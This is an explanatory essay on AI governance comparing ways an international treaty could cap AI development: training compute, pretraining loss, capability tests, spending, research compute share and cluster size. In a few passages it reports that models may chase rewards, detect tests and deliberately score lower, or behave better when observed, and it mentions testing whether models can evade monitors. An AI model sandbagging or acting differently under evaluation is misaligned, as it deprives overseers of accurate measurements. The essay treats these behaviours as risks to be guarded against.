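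Steady reductions also make breaches harder for inspectors to detect. If efficiency triples every year and members lower a cap of 10^24 operations to match, the cap falls to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, which nine Nvidia H100 chips can perform in a year at 40 per cent of full speed. After four years it is about 1.2 × 10^22, which one chip can perform in a year at the same speed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year (g = 10), the cap reaches that level in less than two years. The cap would still correspond to the same capability, but governments would have to detect a breach by anyone who owned a single advanced chip.

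## What an international cap would need in order to hold

A cap that has to keep falling cannot last for decades unless something slows the improvement in training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at MIRI, proposes restrictions on AI research. It is the most detailed design for a training cap, and is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think learning how could take decades.

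### The limits in MIRI's draft

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and at first only they would sit on its governing council. The draft limits both training and chips, and it measures chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |
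| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

A developer planning a run that needs approval would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could pause it if the model developed worrying abilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations at about a million dollars. At the same price per operation, the smallest run needing approval would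 cost about $10,000, which many university groups could afford.

The draft sets a lower limit for further training because governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not modify them heavily. DeepSeek spent roughly 6 × 10^23 operations turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, about six times the draft's limit for further training. The draft's definitions apply to single training runs, so negotiators would still have to decide how to add up several smaller modifications of one model.

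The draft also has a rule for counting operations in different number formats. A developer would count either all the operations it performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Training in 8-bit numbers would therefore not lower the count, while each 32-bit operation could count double.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into them, and their owners would then use the chips remotely. Without this consolidation, inspectors could check the runs developers declared but could not rule out undeclared runs.

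### Why the cap is 10^24

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is hard to translate into particular abilities, and they hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI concedes that "nobody knows" how much compute a dangerous system would need. It accepts that governments adopting its cap would be betting that 10^24 operations, with the methods available when the treaty began, were too few to train a superintelligence.

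MIRI chose this number out of caution. Models trained with slightly more compute, such as DeepSeek-V3, did not seem dangerous in 2025, but MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force and wanted to leave room for better methods in the meantime. It put the monitoring threshold at 10^22 because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models trained with that much compute had seemed harmless.

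The margin below the danger point has since narrowed. If efficiency has tripled every year since DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, a run of 10^24 operations in late 2026 can do what would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations then, nearly three times V3's total. In the July conference version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that advances in AI could weaken it. As long as the danger point is unknown, neither they nor their critics can show whether the remaining margin is wide enough.

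### Restricting research to keep the number's meaning

For a limit of 10^24 training operations to keep its meaning, the treaty would have to stop people from finding better ways to use those operations. No known law of nature fixes what can be achieved with that much training, in the way that physics roughly fixes what can be made with 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Scher and colleagues worry about three kinds of progress. Gradual improvement makes a cap looser every year, but members can anticipate it and lower the number. Sudden improvements are harder to plan for. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs far less computation, and then a limit on training operations would no longer protect anyone.

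The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Officials would decide which of the restricted work to allow under monitoring and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

The restrictions could make a large difference even if they worked imperfectly. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites the researcher Robi Rahman's assumption that efficiency would still grow by 50 per cent a year under an agreement like MIRI's. The table compares this rate with the recent rate of about threefold a year and with the rate under a more successful ban.

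| Yearly gain in efficiency | How long a hundredfold safety margin lasts | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 years | 59,000-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 58-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 25 years | 6-fold |

Nobody has tested whether a ban could slow progress to either of the lower rates. If a ban slowed it to Rahman's figure of 50 per cent a year, the members could revise the cap every few years without falling far behind. They would still have to revise it, because growth at that rate compounds to a factor of about 190,000 over three decades.

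None of the treaties examined earlier restricted research in order to protect a number. The Washington treaty let naval architects put more fighting power into each ton, which they did. Research helped the Montreal Protocol, because chemists found substitutes for the banned substances. Test bans come closest to restricting research, since a designer who can't test a new warhead can't fully rely on it. But seismometers on other continents can detect a large nuclear test, while a small training experiment looks like any other computing job.

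Scher and colleagues find most of their precedents in national law. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A 1951 law lets American agencies forbid inventors from publishing or using their own inventions. These rules mainly keep knowledge from spreading, and the US government kept designing better bombs while they were in force. Under MIRI's agreement, everyone, including governments, would have to stop making certain discoveries. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a closer match because biologists there agreed not to do some experiments with recombinant DNA, but their guidelines were voluntary and covered only a few experiments in a young field. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show a measure is possible without showing that it will work.

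### Whether anyone can police ideas

A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a new training method on paper. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would need to monitor only a small number of people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to building the most advanced models. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum and protection from retaliation.

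Governments might need to watch a much larger group. By the same paper's estimates, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A few people outside the leading companies might develop a new approach to AI using ordinary computers. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that kept inspectors out of its military laboratories would also have trouble proving that it had no secret research programme.

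Testing new ideas still takes chips, however. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. Otherwise companies could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Such reports would be a good check on large experiments but a weak one on small experiments. Patel and Han compared six years of training methods using runs of at most 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's proposed monitoring would begin.

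The list of approved methods partly makes up for this. Someone who discovered a better method in small experiments could not openly use it in a run above 10^22 operations, because inspectors would read the code and reject it. Checking code is much easier than finding out what someone knows. The list would have no effect on smaller runs or on runs hidden from inspectors.

A bigger difficulty is that the draft's interviews and job tracking apply to people, and AI systems now do research too. An AI system produced OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the work. The draft lets people keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. If that is no longer true, inspectors would have to monitor how people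 use models as well as what they train.

Scher and colleagues accept that this kind of monitoring would be harder and might prove impossible, and they use this to argue for acting early. The same point weakens their case as time passes, because each year without an agreement leaves more capable models in use, and the research restrictions were not designed for those models.

### Checking a declared total

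Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^23 operations on 1,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, the run would take about 26 days. An inspector could count the chips against the register, confirm the dates from the logs and compare the resulting compute estimate with 6 × N × D, where N is the model's number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens.

Inspectors could also check electricity use. Parshall estimates that an H100 in use draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds roughly 60 per cent. The declared run should therefore use about 1 gigawatt-hour. If the meter showed 2 gigawatt-hours, inspectors would need to find out what else the data centre had been running. Another check would be to have part of the run repeated on a trusted machine to see whether it gave the declared result.

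These checks are weaker at showing what the chips were working on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators were not trying to disguise it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors inside the building could question staff and examine the hardware, unapproved runs would be extremely hard to hide.

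Chips that could count their own operations and securely report the total would make inspection much easier. Ansari finds that no working prototype exists, and that the tools most useful for verifying a treaty are generally the least mature. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors, records and meters, as the IAEA largely does.

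Records of newly made chips could be very good. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory market. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore follow each chip from production to its registered data centre. This advantage may not last, because China is developing its own supply chain.

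Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records would not show where all of these are, and a training run on 1,000 of them in one place could reach the cap within weeks.

The draft allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but the council must approve each one by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country. Both governments would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies to catch the other cheating, as they do now.

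### Sixteen chips for two years

The chip limit and the training cap work together. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 16 of them ran at full speed for 730 days, or 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, they would perform

16 × 10^15 × 6.3 × 10^7 ≈ 10^24 operations

The largest cluster that could go unregistered would therefore need two years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming that the chips train in 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers and a more typical 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would take about five years. MIRI describes even a two-year run as unprecedentedly long, and authorities would have that time to notice it.

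A lower cap would shorten these times in proportion. The table assumes 10^15 operations per second for each chip.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^23 | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 16 | 2 years | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| 1 | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

If efficiency triples every year, the members would have to lower the cap to 10^23 after about two years. To keep the same two-year safeguard, they would also have to lower the chip limit from 16 to one or two. Many more businesses, universities and individuals would then have to register their hardware. A single server with eight chips already exceeds the current limit if they are Nvidia's newer B200s.

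Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those under 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It therefore plans to monitor the largest data centres from the first day and the smallest clusters only after two years.

More recent work is somewhat more hopeful. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use that much power, but most use far less at night. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had the nearly constant demand that AI training would produce. Utilities already look for smaller loads than this, and Sacramento's utility once gave police lists of customers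 who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

Inspectors can't find every cluster from grid data alone, because a small one could share a meter with a large factory or office. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would need to visit about as many sites as America's workplace-safety agency does, some 30,000 a year. A rich country could afford that on its own territory, but it is far more than the 20 international inspections a year in MIRI's draft, so other governments would mostly have to trust that country's results. Parshall studied only the American grid and had no public data from the meters that utilities use on their neighbourhood lines.

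### How a threshold could lose its force

Barnett writes that a training cap would work only as long as advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and every model developers can train below the cap is safe. The August 2026 paper then considers fifteen developments that could undermine such an agreement and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

Barnett rates four of the fifteen as reversible, and they mostly involve political choices. Governments that refuse inspection can later accept it, for example, and those that fail to punish violations can start. If developers find ways to defeat chip monitoring, inspectors can use stricter methods or have the chips switched off.

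Several developments would be hard to reverse. Chips may spread to so many owners that nobody can track them, or more countries may learn to make them. Societies may come to depend on AI so heavily that voters won't accept limits. Techniques for spreading one training run over many small sites could also make dangerous models less dependent on large clusters.

The remaining five are almost impossible to undo because they involve information that people can copy. Nobody can take back a better algorithm or a dangerous model once it exists. The largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, and no known method can prove that every copy is gone. Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. Once such a model exists, a cap on training would no longer contain the danger, and governments would have to control how people used even small clusters.

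Some of these failures can cause or worsen others. If research restrictions fail, algorithms improve and dangerous models become easier to train. A model that can do AI research then makes the restrictions harder to enforce. Barnett doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return before they had passed it, and recommends that they start tracking chips now even if they never adopt a cap. The ratings are one researcher's judgements. The general pattern is still convincing, because a treaty can recover from a lost vote or a bad inspection but cannot reverse a discovery.

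### Reasons to reject a cap

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still think a cap would be the wrong response. The simplest objection is that it would prevent much useful work. General-purpose models help doctors, engineers and scientists in ways nobody planned for, and a ban on better ones would deprive people of such benefits. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, but officials would have to recognise a promising use in advance, and either council member could veto it.

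A halt might also slow the safety research that is supposed to end it. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. Some AI companies expect to solve those problems with the help of more capable models, which the cap would forbid. Scher and colleagues answer that early models of this kind may be too weak to help or too untrustworthy to rely on. Nobody has good evidence either way, and a long halt would prevent people from gathering some of it.

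Civil libertarians also have reason to object. The agreement would put computing power under government supervision, track researchers and ban certain publications and teaching. American courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately created nuclear information as secret, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested this. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps no more than ten people, could hold unrivalled power. Only readers who think superintelligence is fairly likely and fairly near will find this persuasive.

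Other critics doubt that governments would accept or enforce such terms. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets foreign powers switch off their chips, an option in MIRI's draft. As a last resort, the draft also lets members sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware in countries that break the rules, including countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues consider this threat necessary for deterrence. Carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

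Some advocates of slower AI development doubt that it needs a treaty. The essay *America First* suggests that the United States might slow AI by itself, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, favour starting with a milder measure, but expect it to gain only about a year. They want governments to use that year to build something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

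Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues reason from a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept. At that level of risk, even very burdensome precautions can be worth taking. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 will think that a research ban and an inspection system for every small cluster do far more harm than they prevent. To support the agreement, even someone who accepts the higher figure has to believe it would substantially reduce the risk. If law-abiding countries observed the cap while another country trained in secret, the cap might only change who built the dangerous system.

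## Other quantities a treaty could limit

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve, but replacing it helps only if another quantity works better. Negotiators could instead limit how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, how much a company spends, how much of its computing goes to research, or how many chips it keeps in one place. As with compute, the tests are whether the quantity keeps tracking the danger, whether rival governments would get the same measurement, and whether they could change the limit without a new treaty.

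### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026 to support a proposal for "common limits" on development. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity, perhaps alongside other measurements, and promise not to train past it until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. They would define "better" in advance by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once they reached that milestone, they would set the next limit.

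Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. The limit would be a minimum that a model's loss may not fall below. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At that level, the perplexity is about 2, and a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. The company would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or in about a year and a half at its pace before 2026.

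A loss limit takes account of better pretraining methods automatically. Putting effective compute into the scaling law gives

L = E + a·(C × g^t)^(−b)

A limit on compute C still lets the loss L fall each year as the efficiency factor g^t grows. A limit on L caps the product C × g^t, so the number of operations a developer may use falls by a factor of g every year, without anyone having to estimate g or vote for a cut. The limit also adapts to each developer. If an American company secretly triples its efficiency, it has to stop training after a third as many operations, while foreign developers using older methods keep their full allowance, which a uniform cut in a compute cap would reduce.

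Measuring loss also takes little compute. An inspector would need the model as it was at the end of pretraining and a sample of text it had never seen. Running a million tokens through a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, roughly half an hour of arithmetic for one H100. Developers can take the same measurement during pretraining and stop before they breach the limit.

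Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 240, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, but everyone would still have to use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Governments might find it harder to agree on one, because a model trained mostly on Chinese text will do worse on English, and each side would prefer text on which its own models looked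 weak.

The loss measurement would have to be precise. With the illustrative exponent b = 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.70 to 0.69 takes about 1.3 times as much effective compute if E is zero, and about twice as much if E is 0.4. An error of 0.01 in the loss could therefore matter as much as the usual disagreement between two ways of counting operations.

Pachocki acknowledged some of these problems. According to Larsen and colleagues, the post lists four: the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to tests that anyone could act on, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about the lowest possible loss. The second is serious for a treaty because there is no agreement on how much harm a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. According to Mowshowitz, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's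 chart.

### Anthropic's three objections

In the December reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

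| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared only within each company. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3. Anthropic's recent models show a smaller reversal. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 versus 177.4).

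This evidence is strong because the OpenAI losses are OpenAI's own, and Anthropic supplied only the scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. A loss limit can cap capabilities only if loss gives an upper bound. Ivanov estimates that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the pattern in downloadable models also holds for the leading companies. The slowdown may be smaller, since companies under such a limit would put more effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human.

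Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. Under a cap they would want their loss to look worse than it is, and they would lose almost nothing by this because no customer buys a model for its pretraining loss. They could change how they reduce the size of the adjustments to the model near the end of training, or train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, and sometimes training the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a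 company can have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

The third objection is that if governments limited only pretraining, companies would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous because Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic also compared four models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit, misbehaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

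Four models from one company are thin evidence for a general rule. Kaplan calls the result preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. There is also evidence against such a rule, since OpenAI has found that models with lower losses can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring can improve as well. The claim that companies would shift towards reinforcement learning is better supported than the claim that the shift would make models less safe, and the shift alone would weaken a loss limit.

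Larsen and colleagues add that better pretraining methods would accumulate under a loss limit, because developers could use them only to make permitted models cheaper, whereas under a compute cap developers use each new method as soon as they find it. A spy could steal the accumulated methods, and a country that left the treaty could use them all at once. This problem matters more in a treaty than in a voluntary standard. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, preferably with restrictions on pretraining research, because they value even a temporary delay.

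A loss limit also would not help inspectors find hidden runs. As methods improved, the limit would still mean the same thing for pretraining, but many more organisations would be able to break it. Members would have to raise the minimum loss as post-training improved, while Pachocki's plan would lower it as monitoring improved. A treaty body would have to weigh these changes against each other, with no agreed formula for either.

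### Limiting capability itself

Since compute and loss are both proxies, a treaty could try to limit capability directly. The broadest measures are indices such as Epoch's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical technique for placing test-takers and tests on one scale. In a standard version, a model with ability θ is expected to score

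p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where k describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Statisticians choose the values that best fit all the known results. They can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

The formula also shows that a test that has become too easy barely separates strong models. With k = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model 3 units better scores 95 per cent, and a model 6 units better scores 99.8 per cent. The last two differ greatly in ability, but a few faulty questions could hide the gap. According to 53AI, a Chinese AI site, models went from about 20 per cent in 2024 on a test of reproducing the results of published papers to saturating it fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of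 at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure.

Developers of an index can keep it useful by adding harder tests, but these can change the estimates for older models. A treaty that set a limit of 180 would need to tie the scale to particular models, much as a standard weight once defined the kilogram. Members would also need to agree on who writes the new tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so the test writers could have less time than they planned.

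Test conditions also affect the score. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. If a treaty set the limit at 178, Fable 5.2 would exceed it and GPT-6.2 Astra would not, possibly only because of this difference in configuration.

A broad score can also miss a specific danger, since two models with the same index score might differ greatly in how well they can help someone make a pathogen. Dangerous-capability tests measure such abilities directly, such as whether a model can break into a protected computer or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Of the quantities a treaty could limit, these test results are the most closely related to the harm it is meant to prevent. But governments may not want to share the most informative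 tests, because a realistic test of weapons knowledge can itself contain secrets.

Kaplan considers capability scores harder to game than loss, because a company can lower a score only by making its product worse or lying about it, and an auditor has a good chance of catching the lie. This argument is convincing for general skills that customers pay for, but less so for a skill like designing weapons, which a company can suppress for the test without losing business. It is also less convincing for a model that can detect a test and deliberately score lower. Pachocki expects models to become better at detecting both testing and training.

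The biggest drawback of capping capabilities is that tests may reveal the relevant skills too late. Inspectors can test partly trained versions, but most of these skills may appear only after reinforcement learning, when the developer already has a model that a thief could copy. A capability limit is therefore better for controlling how people use a finished model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests making companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a similar waiting period, measured in days. Calendar time is easy to count if everyone agrees when training ended.

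Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating it for each company. Their example is a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk a month, which would permit about 11 per cent over a year. They concede that such estimates are subjective, and rival governments would be even less likely to agree on them than on a test score.

### Limiting what a company spends

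Another approach is to regulate the company rather than its individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules could apply once a company's spending on AI research and development reached a certain level. They reasoned that training compute was becoming a poorer guide to a model's abilities and that many risks arise from how a developer behaves as a whole. For example, a careless company can lose control of a model before it finishes training or releases it.

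A spending threshold avoids most disputes about what counts as part of a training run. Synthetic data, discarded experiments and reinforcement learning all cost money, and accountants already record the spending. Tax authorities and auditors could check the total for a listed company. But a military laboratory's budget may be secret, and the same research can cost very different amounts in California and Hangzhou. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries or partners, so a treaty would need rules for adding those amounts together.

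Spending works much better as a trigger than as a cap. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 10^24 operations, $1 billion would buy 10^27, ten times California's threshold. To keep training below 10^24 by limiting spending, governments would have to restrict any organisation with $1 million to spend on AI, including thousands of ordinary businesses.

A budget limit also loosens faster than a compute limit. If each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and algorithmic efficiency triples, the same budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute a year later. Indexing the limit to inflation would loosen it further by raising the dollar figure. A spending threshold is more durable as a way to identify the leading developers, because competition keeps pushing their budgets up. A treaty body could revise the threshold once a year from published accounts, but it would still miss a small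 firm that copied a larger rival's methods.

### Limiting the share of compute used for research

Larsen and Dean would let AI companies keep all their chips but limit how many they use for research that makes AI more capable. In their illustrative breakdown, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for this research and 19 per cent to serve customers. They modelled a 15 per cent cap on the research share, under which the company would move the freed computing to customers and safety work.

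The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, on what hardware and for how long. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit and have both AI and human reviewers classify each job. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes the company's compute allocation as one of three published measures, so at least part of this is practical.

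The weak point is deciding what counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define crisply. Work on making a model follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. A conversation with a customer becomes research if the company later trains on it. Larsen and Dean argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even against a company trying to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all its computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent. Lifland and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the share of computing reserved for safety. Companies would then have little reason to hide valuable capabilities research there, because their rivals could read it.

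Capping research's share of a company's computing also leaves the total unlimited. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research computing by a factor of about 4.3. If the company triples its chips every year, research computing returns to its old level in about 16 months, and each operation will achieve more by then. This roughly fits Larsen and Dean's estimate that their cap would gain about a year. To hold research computing constant after that, the members would have to keep reducing the percentage or limit the total as well.

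Governments with fewer chips would have another reason to object, because equal percentages would preserve the current ranking of countries by computing power, much like the naval ratio that Japan eventually rejected. Fifteen per cent of a very large American company's computing power could exceed everything a smaller foreign rival owns.

### Limiting the size of chip clusters

MIRI's draft already uses cluster size to decide which hardware owners must register. A treaty could go further and forbid any cluster above a certain size. If the limit were 1,000 H100-equivalents, the largest legal cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year at 40 per cent of full speed. The limit would apply whether the owner used the cluster for pretraining, reinforcement learning or running models, so inspectors would not have to decide which operations belonged to a training run.

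Inspectors can count the chips, but they would need an agreed definition of a cluster, and the 2006 export formula did not cover networks of ordinary servers. AI developers are learning to train across distant sites, so a limit on each building would encourage them to use more buildings. They could get around a limit on each owner by setting up more companies.

Measuring in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, provided the conversion formula is updated for new designs. It does not account for better algorithms, so members would still have to keep lowering the cluster limit. That would be harder than lowering a compute cap, which forbids only future training runs, because owners would have to dismantle or hand over machines they had already bought, including those serving customers. A registration threshold is easier to tighten, because owners only have to report what they have and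 admit inspectors.

### Compute beside its alternatives

| Quantity | Who could check it | When it is known | How it loses its meaning | How members could revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cloud companies and inspectors, from chips and logs | Before training | Better methods yield more per operation | New number or scheduled cuts |
| Pretraining loss | Inspectors with the pretrained model and shared text | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Post-training adds capability; developers can game it | Raise or lower the minimum loss |
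| Capability index | Independent testers | Fully only after post-training | Tests saturate; testing conditions differ | Add harder tests and fix the scale |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Specialists, some with secret knowledge | Fully only after post-training | Models may hide skills; defences improve | Replace tests as threats change |
| Company spending | Accountants and tax authorities | In budgets; confirmed after the year ends | Each dollar buys more capability | Yearly adjustment |
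| Share of compute for research | Auditors inside the company | Every few weeks | Total computing grows | Reduce the share or limit the total |
| Cluster size | Inspectors, from chips and electricity | Before training | Better methods; training over many sites | Lower limit, at the owners' expense |

Training compute still has the advantages that first attracted regulators, since developers know it in advance and outsiders can check it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what a pretraining run would produce, but this benefit has faded as reinforcement learning has grown. Capability tests reveal much more about the danger than compute does, but they come late and depend on the developer's cooperation.

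### Using compute to select and tests to decide

Because the two measures fail in different ways, governments could use them at different stages, as Heim and Koessler recommend for domestic law. A developer planning a run above a low threshold, say 10^24 operations, would notify the treaty's inspectors, who would track the loss during pretraining and test the model before the developer used it internally or released it. Depending on the test results, the developer could proceed, would have to add safeguards or would have to stop.

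Kaplan favours something similar for companies. According to 机器之心, the proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. That access matters because Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, almost 7 points above anything it had released. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators.

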